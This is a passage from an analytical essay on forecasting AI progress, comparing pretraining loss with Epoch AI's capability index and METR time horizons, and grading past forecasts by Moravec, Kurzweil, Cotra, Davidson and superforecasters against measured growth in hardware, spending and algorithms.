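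Pretraining compute predicts the best scores on knowledge tests reasonably well, at least within the range of compute observed so far. But it predicts scores poorly in mathematics, where methods have improved much faster than the curve relating compute to scores accounts for.

### Flat loss and rising capability from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's measurements of its models' loss on its own code show how far loss and capability can diverge. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. Loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. The main exception was the much larger GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5 a year later.

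Capability rose over the same period, from 126 on the ECI for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Epoch AI uses two trend lines, one rising 6 points a year before reasoning models and one rising 14 points a year since. At the changeover in September 2024, the second line starts almost 5 points above the first, so the first reasoning models brought an immediate gain equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, followed by faster growth.

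Estimates of the acceleration's size and date depend on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated it to April 2024 and estimated that the growth rate rose by 90%, while the newer rates imply a rise of about 130%. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. Both measures show an acceleration, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because developers increasingly train on the kinds of task that both contain.

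GPT-4o and o3, the two models with similar losses, are a closer comparison. They have ECI scores of 128.8 and 147.1 in Epoch AI's September data. This 18-point gap is smaller than the 22-point gap in the scores Lorica reported, but either equals more than three years of progress at the old rate. ECI scores shift slightly when Epoch AI updates the index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one release and 153.1 in another, so comparisons should use scores from a single release.

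The flat loss does not contradict the scaling law, because most leading models of this period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training compute instead of release date, which would test the law directly.

It is harder to explain why better algorithms did not lower the loss. If pretraining efficiency tripled each year, it rose about 20-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At constant compute, and with an exponent of 0.185, that gain should have removed more than 40% of the loss above *E*. OpenAI probably used much of the improvement to build cheaper models instead of better predictors. Alternatively, pretraining methods may have improved more slowly than the efficiency estimates suggest.

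### What post-training added

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work.

Researchers can measure the gain after pretraining by comparing models that share a pretrained base. The Chinese company DeepSeek built four models from one base, DeepSeek-V3, within about five months.

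| Model | Release | Long reasoning | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | No | 137.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Yes | 142.0 |

Further post-training raised the score by 4.0 points among the models without long reasoning and by 2.3 among those with it. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than the original V3, but that difference reflects both reinforcement learning and the extra computing R1 uses to reason. The base model's loss was the same throughout, so a forecast based on loss would have predicted no improvement.

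Ivanov estimates that, at equal loss, open-weight models gain 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the open-weight frontier rises 13.3 points a year. The estimate covers models from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores.

Gains at equal loss could make up a quite different share of progress at companies such as OpenAI. Open-weight developers can copy reasoning methods that others have developed, and all of Ivanov's models were released after reasoning methods were introduced. In OpenAI's data from 2023 to 2025, the share of progress from sources other than loss looks much closer to 100%.

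### What inference compute added

The effect of inference on the 2024 acceleration cannot be separated from that of the new training methods because, according to Epoch AI, the use of both grew together. OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing per question than the standard versions, give a rough idea of what extra inference can add. The Pro version scores 1.8 ECI points more than the standard one for GPT-5.2, 2.1 more for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 more for GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, these gaps equal six to eleven weeks of progress. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the comparison omits the gain from the lengthy reasoning that the standard models already do.

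Researchers disagree about whether recent progress depends on unsustainable spending. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of using AI is rising exponentially and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found, in a study of inference prices, that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, takes the opposing view in its post *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*.

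A reader of that post suggested a simple test: compare how fast inference costs and time horizons double. This works because paying a person to do a task costs more the longer the task takes. If the time horizon and the cost of running the model on tasks of that length both double every six months, the model's cost relative to a person's stays the same. If the model's cost doubles every four months instead, each year it becomes twice as expensive relative to a person, and if it doubles every eight months, each year it becomes about 30% cheaper.

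The dispute matters less over several years because prices are falling. The price of a fixed level of performance on difficult science questions recently fell by a factor of about five each year. At that rate, a task that costs 25 times too much to automate today would become affordable in two years. High inference costs can therefore delay the practical use of an ability until well after a model first shows it on a benchmark. They would also slow the benchmark trend if developers had been raising spending per task and could no longer do so.

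### Why loss fell faster in 2026

METR's estimate of a sevenfold acceleration comes from two straight lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's loss data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, which has an even lower loss. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

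The ratio between the two rates is unstable because the earlier rate is close to zero. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is more than the fitted line falls in three years. Most of the measured progress before 2026 therefore came from that one early step. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate but more than three years at the earlier one.

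Outsiders also find it hard to convert a fall in loss into effective compute, because they do not know *E* for OpenAI's code. Suppose γ is 0.185 and loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76. The fall takes about 5 times as much effective compute if *E* is 0.3, 12 times as much if *E* is 0.5, and nearly 900 times as much if *E* is 0.7.

One explanation for the faster fall is that OpenAI resumed larger training runs after a long pause. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used its greatly expanded computing capacity for several larger runs. gw estimates a gap of five or six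 months between Spud and GPT-6.2. That would be enough time for a major run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

gw presents this as the explanation others have to beat, not as established fact. It fits the timing well, and it also explains why loss was flat beforehand. It implies that part of the fall is temporary, because a company can apply two years of stored-up research only once.

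AI systems may also have sped up research, which would have more lasting consequences because better models could help produce still better ones. But a model released in February or March 2026 had to begin training by about the end of 2025, using methods researchers had already found. AI assistance is therefore a more plausible cause of the later improvements than of the initial turn. Pachocki also expects the main effect to come in the future, and considers a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027.

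Some of the pattern could be a measurement artefact. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. If uncorrected, this change would hide real progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for it.

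OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He objects too that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters little, at least for open-weight models. Losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and the main result was the same whichever was used. Ivanov also adjusted for differences between tokenisers.

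Larger runs and accumulated research were probably the main cause of the fall in loss after February 2026, and AI assistance may have contributed to the later models. A tokeniser change in 2024 could account for part of the flat stretch, but it could not have caused the later fall.

### Anthropic's loss curve and the limits of loss

In December 2026, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which provides a partial check on OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels cannot be compared, but the different shapes of the curves support the view that the pause was specific to OpenAI.

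Kaplan wrote partly to assess Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's main objection, which also applies to forecasting, is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased measured capabilities but hardly changed loss. Lorica's summary of Kaplan's post adds that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and time to find better training methods while they wait. If developers adopted such limits, the past relationship between loss and capability would become an even poorer guide to capability.

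The reverse problem appeared in 2026, when loss fell much faster but capability gains did not speed up to match. METR found no break in the ECI or its own capability index at that point. This fits Epoch AI's scores, in which the ECI frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a December 5 research note. They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks without any fall in loss. OpenAI's earlier progress may have come mostly from better use of output tokens and its recent progress more from better pretraining, with overall progress continuing at a similar rate throughout.

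METR describes such notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports. The idea fits the flat loss of 2023 to 2025, but it requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the same time as the other sped up. Another possibility is that scores lag behind improvements in pretraining, because developers need time to adapt their post-training to a new base model.

### One acceleration per laboratory

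The acceleration of the ECI frontier in 2024 may have come from changes at a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's models began improving faster that year and came to dominate the frontier, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. On this account, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, probably because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help its researchers.

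Epoch AI's September data allow a rough check, using the first and last model in each period.

| Developer | First and last model | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | September 2024 to April 2026 | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2023 to September 2025 | 12.4 |
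| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 |

The timing supports nostalgebraist's claim, but the rates are uncertain. OpenAI's early rate is especially sensitive to GPT-4's score, which could plausibly be 5 points lower. Anthropic's later rate depends heavily on Claude Fable 5, and falls to 16.4 points a year if the period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier.

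That sensitivity suggests a jump between model classes as well as faster progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal capability scores and found that the data matched well with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. METR had rejected the idea of a jump alone. There are too few models to tell whether the steeper slope came from reinforcement learning, larger models or AI-assisted research.

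If each company gains once from adopting the same methods, the industry's rate of progress should level off rather than keep doubling after the leading companies have adopted them. If AI assistance is responsible for the faster progress, progress could accelerate further as the assistants improve. Scores from several more generations of models, separated by company, would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the ECI trend since September 2024 is a better starting point for forecasting general capability than OpenAI's loss curve, whose recent slope is based on less than a year of data.

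## How earlier forecasts built on these curves have fared

Forecasters have extended these curves for decades. Some used hardware alone, some used all three drivers, and some extrapolated capability itself. Most tried to predict when human-level AI or transformative AI would arrive, the latter meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That transformation has not happened, so nobody can judge the predicted dates yet. But each forecast also assumes certain growth rates, and several of those assumptions have already turned out right or wrong.

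### Hardware alone

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. Computer vision programs needed about 10⁹ instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020.

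Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. At the prices Epoch AI recorded for 2025, $1,000 spent on Nvidia's GB200 bought about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, close to Moravec's figure. Kurzweil's figure, 10¹⁶, was about 150 times higher than what $1,000 bought. With growth of 49% a year, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2038, some 18 years later than Kurzweil forecast. Kurzweil missed partly because he expected the growth rate itself to keep rising.

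Moravec argued that AI programs had improved as fast as researchers got access to better computers, so software needed no forecast of its own. Kurzweil treated software separately, expecting scientists to scan the brain in increasing detail and copy its methods. He expected a computer to pass for a human in conversation by 2029.

If human-level AI arrives around 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, his method will deserve little credit. Developers did not copy the brain, and training a neural network takes far more computing than running the finished model. A machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 100 years to train GPT-3 and about 160,000 years to train Grok 4. Companies solved this problem by buying hundreds of thousands of chips and improving their algorithms, and a curve of computing per dollar includes neither. Kurzweil's date would be right because leaving out spending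 and algorithms offset his other error, which was expecting hardware to improve faster than it did. Moravec and Kurzweil both deserve credit for the broader claim that progress in AI would depend on the supply of computing.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the first prominent forecast to combine all three drivers. Its logic comes down to one division:

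years until transformative AI = (log₁₀ *R* − log₁₀ *C*) / *G*

Here *R* is the training compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, *C* is the compute of the largest training run in 2020, and *G* is the yearly growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude. Cotra could not measure *R* directly, so she took a weighted average of guesses based on biology. These included the computing a human brain does over a lifetime, the computing done by all animal brains over evolution, and the compute that might be needed to train a network as powerful as the brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040.

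In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar collects the reasoning behind Cotra's other inputs. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and that spending would eventually grow only as fast as the largest national economy. The 2025 forecast was good, given that Grok 4 cost about half as much and GPT-3 had cost under $5 million only five years earlier. The growth Cotra assumed after 2025 already looks too slow. At a steady rate, it implies a cost of about $4.6 billion in 2030, compared with $17 billion if training compute grows only 3-fold a year from Grok 4.

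Cotra's starting estimate of computing per dollar was too low. In her 2022 update she wrote that a newer chip delivered two to three times as much computing per dollar as the one she had used, that large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and that utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Together these corrections raise computing per dollar 6- to 14-fold.

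The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to about 1.3 times a year because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. She also thought that such a model might require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had worked less on this input than on any other.

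### Davidson's model and Crox's report card

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's framework to include AI systems that help with research before they can do every job. In this model, more effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks. Its work adds to human research effort, which speeds up progress in chips and algorithms and raises effective compute further. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, he forecast that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to 100%, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

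In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander discussed the comparison in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and applied it to Cotra's forecast too. In his account, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 3 instead of 1.3. The share of the miss that came from algorithms is:

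ln(3 / 1.3) / ln(10.7 / 3.6) = 0.84 / 1.09 ≈ 77%

The other 23% came from training compute, which grew about 3.6-fold a year. These figures imply that the forecasters expected 2.8-fold growth. They underestimated it partly because neither allowed for longer training runs.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that human-level AI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than 2020 models. The table shows how long that growth would take at constant rates, starting in 2020.

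| Rates used | Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the forecasters expected | 3.6× a year | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Training compute corrected | 4.6× a year | 18.0 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3× a year | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× a year | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to slow after 2025. The table supports Alexander's conclusion that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast close to today's forecasts.

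Algorithms account for a smaller share of the forecast error in Crox's own figures for Davidson's model. In those figures, effective compute was expected to grow about 2.5 times a year but actually grew about 12 times a year. From these figures, algorithms account for 53% of the error and training compute for nearly all the rest.

Growth rates also do not explain the whole change in the date. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's calculation, those numbers alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The lower requirement alone gave 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. Crox's final estimate of about 2030 allows for slower growth in spending and research. Roughly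 half of the revision therefore rests on an estimate of how much research AI could automate, which is much harder to check than a growth rate.

### How firm the verdict is

The "actual" rate of algorithmic progress in this comparison is an estimate from the 2024 scaling-law study, which gave a very wide range. If the true rate was 1.5 times a year, the bottom of that range, Cotra's forecast of 1.3 was nearly right, and algorithms account for only 36% of the forecast's error. If it was 10 times a year, Anson Ho's central estimate in 2026, they account for 89%. Aaron Scher's catch-up rates for MIRI suggest an even larger error, but Cotra was forecasting progress at the frontier rather than catch-up.

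Alexander also judges Cotra's date against current forecasts, most of which fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Those forecasts may also be wrong, and many use Epoch AI's data or models derived from Cotra's, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Only the arrival of transformative AI could properly test the compute requirement. With Cotra's growth rates, a requirement of about 10²⁹ FLOP would also have given a date of 2030. Someone could therefore predict the right year with *R* wrong by several orders of magnitude and *G* wrong in the opposite direction. There is some evidence against the lowest requirements. Cotra's estimates for a brain-sized network depended on how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. Models now complete many tasks that take people hours, and the economy has not been transformed, so planning over seconds was evidently not enough. According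 to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel.

### The objections of Yudkowsky and Nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method because he distrusted the biological anchors and expected researchers to discover a new approach that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. He argued by analogy that nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 with any reasonable multiple of the effort it took in 1920. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

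Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that no such break has occurred. He counts only two sharp changes in the trends: training runs began growing faster around 2010, and time horizons began growing faster in 2024. Cotra already knew about the first, and he considers the second too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. That assessment is fair for the initial jump from reasoning models but less convincing for the growth rate that followed, because a doubled rate sustained for a decade would greatly change the forecast.

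Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s even if existing methods would take that long, because someone would probably find better ones first. This part of his argument has held up better, although existing methods have so far progressed fast enough that nobody has needed to replace them.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model, for all its detail, depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for enough decades, even a very wasteful method of building AI becomes affordable. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI seems likely to reach the required level before Moore's law ends. The measured growth supports Alexander's reply, because spending and algorithms contributed much more to it than cheaper hardware did.

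Nostalgebraist argued more generally that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak inputs. As a secondary example, he mentioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which rested on a single paper about image classifiers and turned out to be the input that mattered most.

Cotra could have made a better forecast with the evidence available in 2020. Hernandez and Brown's work also contained the translation result, a gain of 3.9 times a year. Combined with the expected growth in training compute, that rate gives 10.8-fold growth in effective compute, almost exactly the actual growth Alexander reports. Choosing the translation result over the image result would have been luck, but a range wide enough to include both would have given dates in the early 2030s a substantial probability. Marius Hobbhahn made a similar criticism in 2022, writing that the model was overconfident because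 it used single values for core inputs instead of distributions.

### The superforecasters' inputs

Cotra's errors look modest compared with those of a group with no stake in her model. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast long-run risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Three of the questions corresponded to inputs in Cotra's model: the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run and efficiency on image classification.

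Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into the model and left everything else unchanged. This produced a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100, moving the median from about 2050 to the late 2080s. Slower growth in spending made the largest difference.

The spending forecasts proved too low almost immediately. One team's median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $25 million, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and the final run cost about $40 million. Forecasters had argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets and that training text was running short. Some expected GPT-4 to be little larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

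In their hardware forecasts, many participants, though skilled at forecasting in general, took their starting price from an outdated Wikipedia article, and some predicted future prices worse than those already available. According to one team's summary, five of its eight forecasters on the question had used faulty data.

The exercise leaves out the participants' doubts about the model itself. They did not accept Cotra's compute requirement or her framework, and their own timelines were longer than the model's output. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.75% that annual economic growth would exceed 15% at any time before 2100. The failed input forecasts do not refute that judgement, but they are a reason to give less weight to the group's views on AI.

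### Extrapolating capability directly

Forecasters can do without a compute requirement by extrapolating a measure of capability. METR's time horizon has the best-known track record among such measures. In the original data, released in March 2025, the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

Horizons soon grew faster than the trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have given about two hours by November, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes. That model's very wide uncertainty interval included the prediction, so this result alone could not show that the trend had changed. The evidence for a change came from several models together. METR's revised data for 2024 and 2025 show a doubling about every four months, which multiplies the horizon by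 64 over two years, compared with 11 at the original rate.

METR found the measured trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Some forecasters expected more acceleration than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described time horizons growing at an increasing rate. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later judged that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace described. Members of the group also built a model that used METR's horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", which they define as AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their 2026 update moved the forecast slightly earlier.

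The acceleration also fits poorly with models that link time horizons to compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' framework, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The framework relies on both having grown at steady rates in the past, and it excludes the possibility that AI research accelerates itself through software alone. In 2024 and 2025, horizon growth sped up while growth in the training compute of most leading models slowed. The relationship may still hold over longer periods, but for those two years it would have wrongly predicted slower horizon growth.

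### Which curve predicts best

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which shape of curve best predicts capability. The eight curves it tried ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, the coding test that allows only five attempts. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier models, used it to predict later ones, and refitted it as each new model was added. The main comparison used the errors in predictions up to six months ahead.

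On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not show whether progress changed speed once or is still speeding up. The difference hardly matters for a six-month forecast, but over several years the curves diverge enormously. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, though Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

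The two-line model has an advantage in this test, because a forecaster in early 2024 did not know that reasoning models were coming or that they would deserve a separate line. The result is therefore better evidence of how to describe the change than of whether anyone could have predicted it. Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

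A forecast that missed the acceleration would have underestimated ECI scores by a growing margin. In Epoch AI's earlier data, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. Extending the old rate of 6 points a year gives 142 for November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, and 148 for November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 26 points above that projection, or more than four years of progress at the old rate.

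The newer trend has done much better. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150, and adding 14 points a year from its release in August 2025 gives 165.5 for mid-September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 at that time. The trend gives 168 for November, which put Claude Fable 5.2 about 6 points, or five months, ahead. Part of that lead may come from changes to the index, because the November newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra 169 instead of 166. One model above the trend is weak evidence of another acceleration.

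### Comparing the errors

The table shows what each forecast got wrong. The last two rows are projections of a past trend, and neither METR nor Epoch AI committed to them as forecasts.

| Forecast | Curve | Prediction | Outcome so far | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Computing per dollar | 10¹⁴ operations a second in cheap machines in the 2020s | Nearly met | Left out training compute |
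| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing per dollar | 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 by 2020 | 150 times short in 2025 | Hardware growth too fast |
| Cotra, 2020 | All three drivers | Transformative AI by 2052 (median) | Undecided | Algorithmic growth too slow |
| XPT team, 2022 | Training cost | $25 million by the end of 2024 | Exceeded in 2022 | Spending too low |
| Davidson, 2023 | All three drivers, with AI doing research | Full automation around 2040 | Undecided | Compute and algorithmic growth too slow |
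| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | Capability | Doubling every 7 months | About every 4 months in 2024–2025 | Change of slope |
| ECI before reasoning models | Capability | 148 in November 2026 | 174 | Change of slope |

An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more when the target is further away. In the example with a target twelve orders of magnitude away, expecting 3.6-fold annual growth instead of 10.7-fold delays the forecast date by ten years. For a target two orders of magnitude away, the delay is 1.7 years. Analysts can also detect this error early because the inputs are measurable every year, so they could correct Cotra's algorithmic rate long before 2052.

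If a forecast's compute requirement is wrong, each order of magnitude of error shifts the predicted date by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by about one year at 10.7-fold, so the error matters less when progress is faster. However, tracking the inputs does not reveal the error. If capability depends on something other than effective compute, every input could follow its predicted path and the date could still be wrong.

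A change of slope affects only forecasts that extend past it, and the error grows the further they extend. Such a change is also hard to recognise when it happens. METR (2026) describes acceleration in capability as a lagging measure, because it appears only once a finished model has the new abilities. Epoch AI's comparison of curves came out 19 months after the first reasoning models. Tracking training compute would not have revealed the change earlier, because its growth at the best-performing companies was slowing when capability growth sped up.

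## Building a forecast from the drivers

Before extrapolating any trend, a forecaster needs to know whether the question is about the best AI system at some future date or the cost of something AI can already do, because the two depend on different drivers.

### Frontier questions and cost questions

The capability of the best system depends on hardware, spending and algorithms together, because its developer can buy more computing as well as cheaper computing. The cost of matching an existing capability depends only on hardware and algorithms:

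cost of matching = training compute needed / price-performance

Better methods reduce the compute needed, and better chips raise price-performance. The leading developers' budgets appear nowhere in the formula, so spending drops out. The time until a capability comes within a given budget is:

years = log₁₀(cost today / budget) / (hardware growth + algorithmic growth, in OOM a year)

Grok 4, for example, cost about $500 million to train in 2025. A developer with $5 million can match it once the cost has fallen by two orders of magnitude (OOM). That takes 3.1 years if hardware improves by 0.17 OOM a year and algorithms by 0.48 OOM (3-fold). It takes 1.7 years if algorithms improve by 1 OOM (10-fold) a year, which is closer to the measured catch-up rates.

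Running costs can be forecast the same way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year overall, or 0.7 to 1.0 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming GPU under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the GPQA Diamond science questions in December 2024, and an LG model small enough to run on such a card scored 74% the following July. Chips improve by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5 in 6 to 12 months, so most of the gain came from getting the same performance out of smaller models. For example, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in Epoch AI's data, and Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium beat its GPQA score ten months later with 14 billion.

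Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. On LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, Phi 3 Medium still trailed GPT-4. Google's Gemma 2 27B was the first consumer-sized model in the data to pass GPT-4 there, a year after the GPT-4 version it is compared with came out. Epoch AI pointed out that regulators who restrict a new capability at the frontier may have less than a year before anyone can run it at home.

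Spending still affects these costs indirectly. Large companies paid to train the small models and then gave them away, and some of the models learned by imitating larger ones. If frontier spending collapsed, catch-up would probably slow too.

### The drivers in one table

The table puts the growth rates from earlier sections on a common scale. The hardware and spending rates come from Epoch AI's dashboard. For algorithms, it shows both the 3-fold rate that several statistical studies support and Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold.

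| Driver | Growth per year | OOM per year | Share with algorithms at 3× | Share with algorithms at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.49× | 0.17 | 14% | 10% |
| Spending | 3.5× | 0.54 | 46% | 32% |
| Algorithms | 3× or 10× | 0.48 or 1.00 | 40% | 58% |
| All three (frontier questions) | 16× or 52× | 1.19 or 1.72 | 100% | 100% |
| Hardware and algorithms (cost questions) | 4.5× or 15× | 0.65 or 1.17 | – | – |

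Algorithms overtake spending as the largest driver of AI progress when they improve more than 3.5-fold a year. This threshold is inside the central range of 3- to 6-fold for frontier progress, so the largest driver depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Ho's 80% interval for algorithms, 2- to 50-fold, runs from 0.30 to 1.70 OOM a year. Its width of 1.4 OOM is about twice the combined growth of hardware and spending.

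Hardware is the smallest driver in both cases, so a forecaster who predicted chip prices exactly but guessed at spending and algorithmic progress would still know little about frontier capabilities.

### If spending growth slows

Suppose growth in training spending falls from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, perhaps because lenders pull back, while chips keep improving at the same rate. Training compute then grows by 0.35 OOM a year instead of 0.72. The effect on total progress depends on what happens to algorithms.

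If algorithms are independent of compute and keep improving 3-fold a year, effective compute grows by:

0.17 + 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.83 OOM a year

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, it falls by about half, to 0.23 OOM a year, and the total is only 0.58. This could happen if research depends on large experiments, or if many of the gains depend on scale.

| Algorithms before the slowdown | Total before | Total after, algorithms independent | Total after, algorithms slow with compute |
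|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.19 OOM | 0.83 OOM | 0.58 OOM |
| 10× a year | 1.72 OOM | 1.35 OOM | 0.84 OOM |

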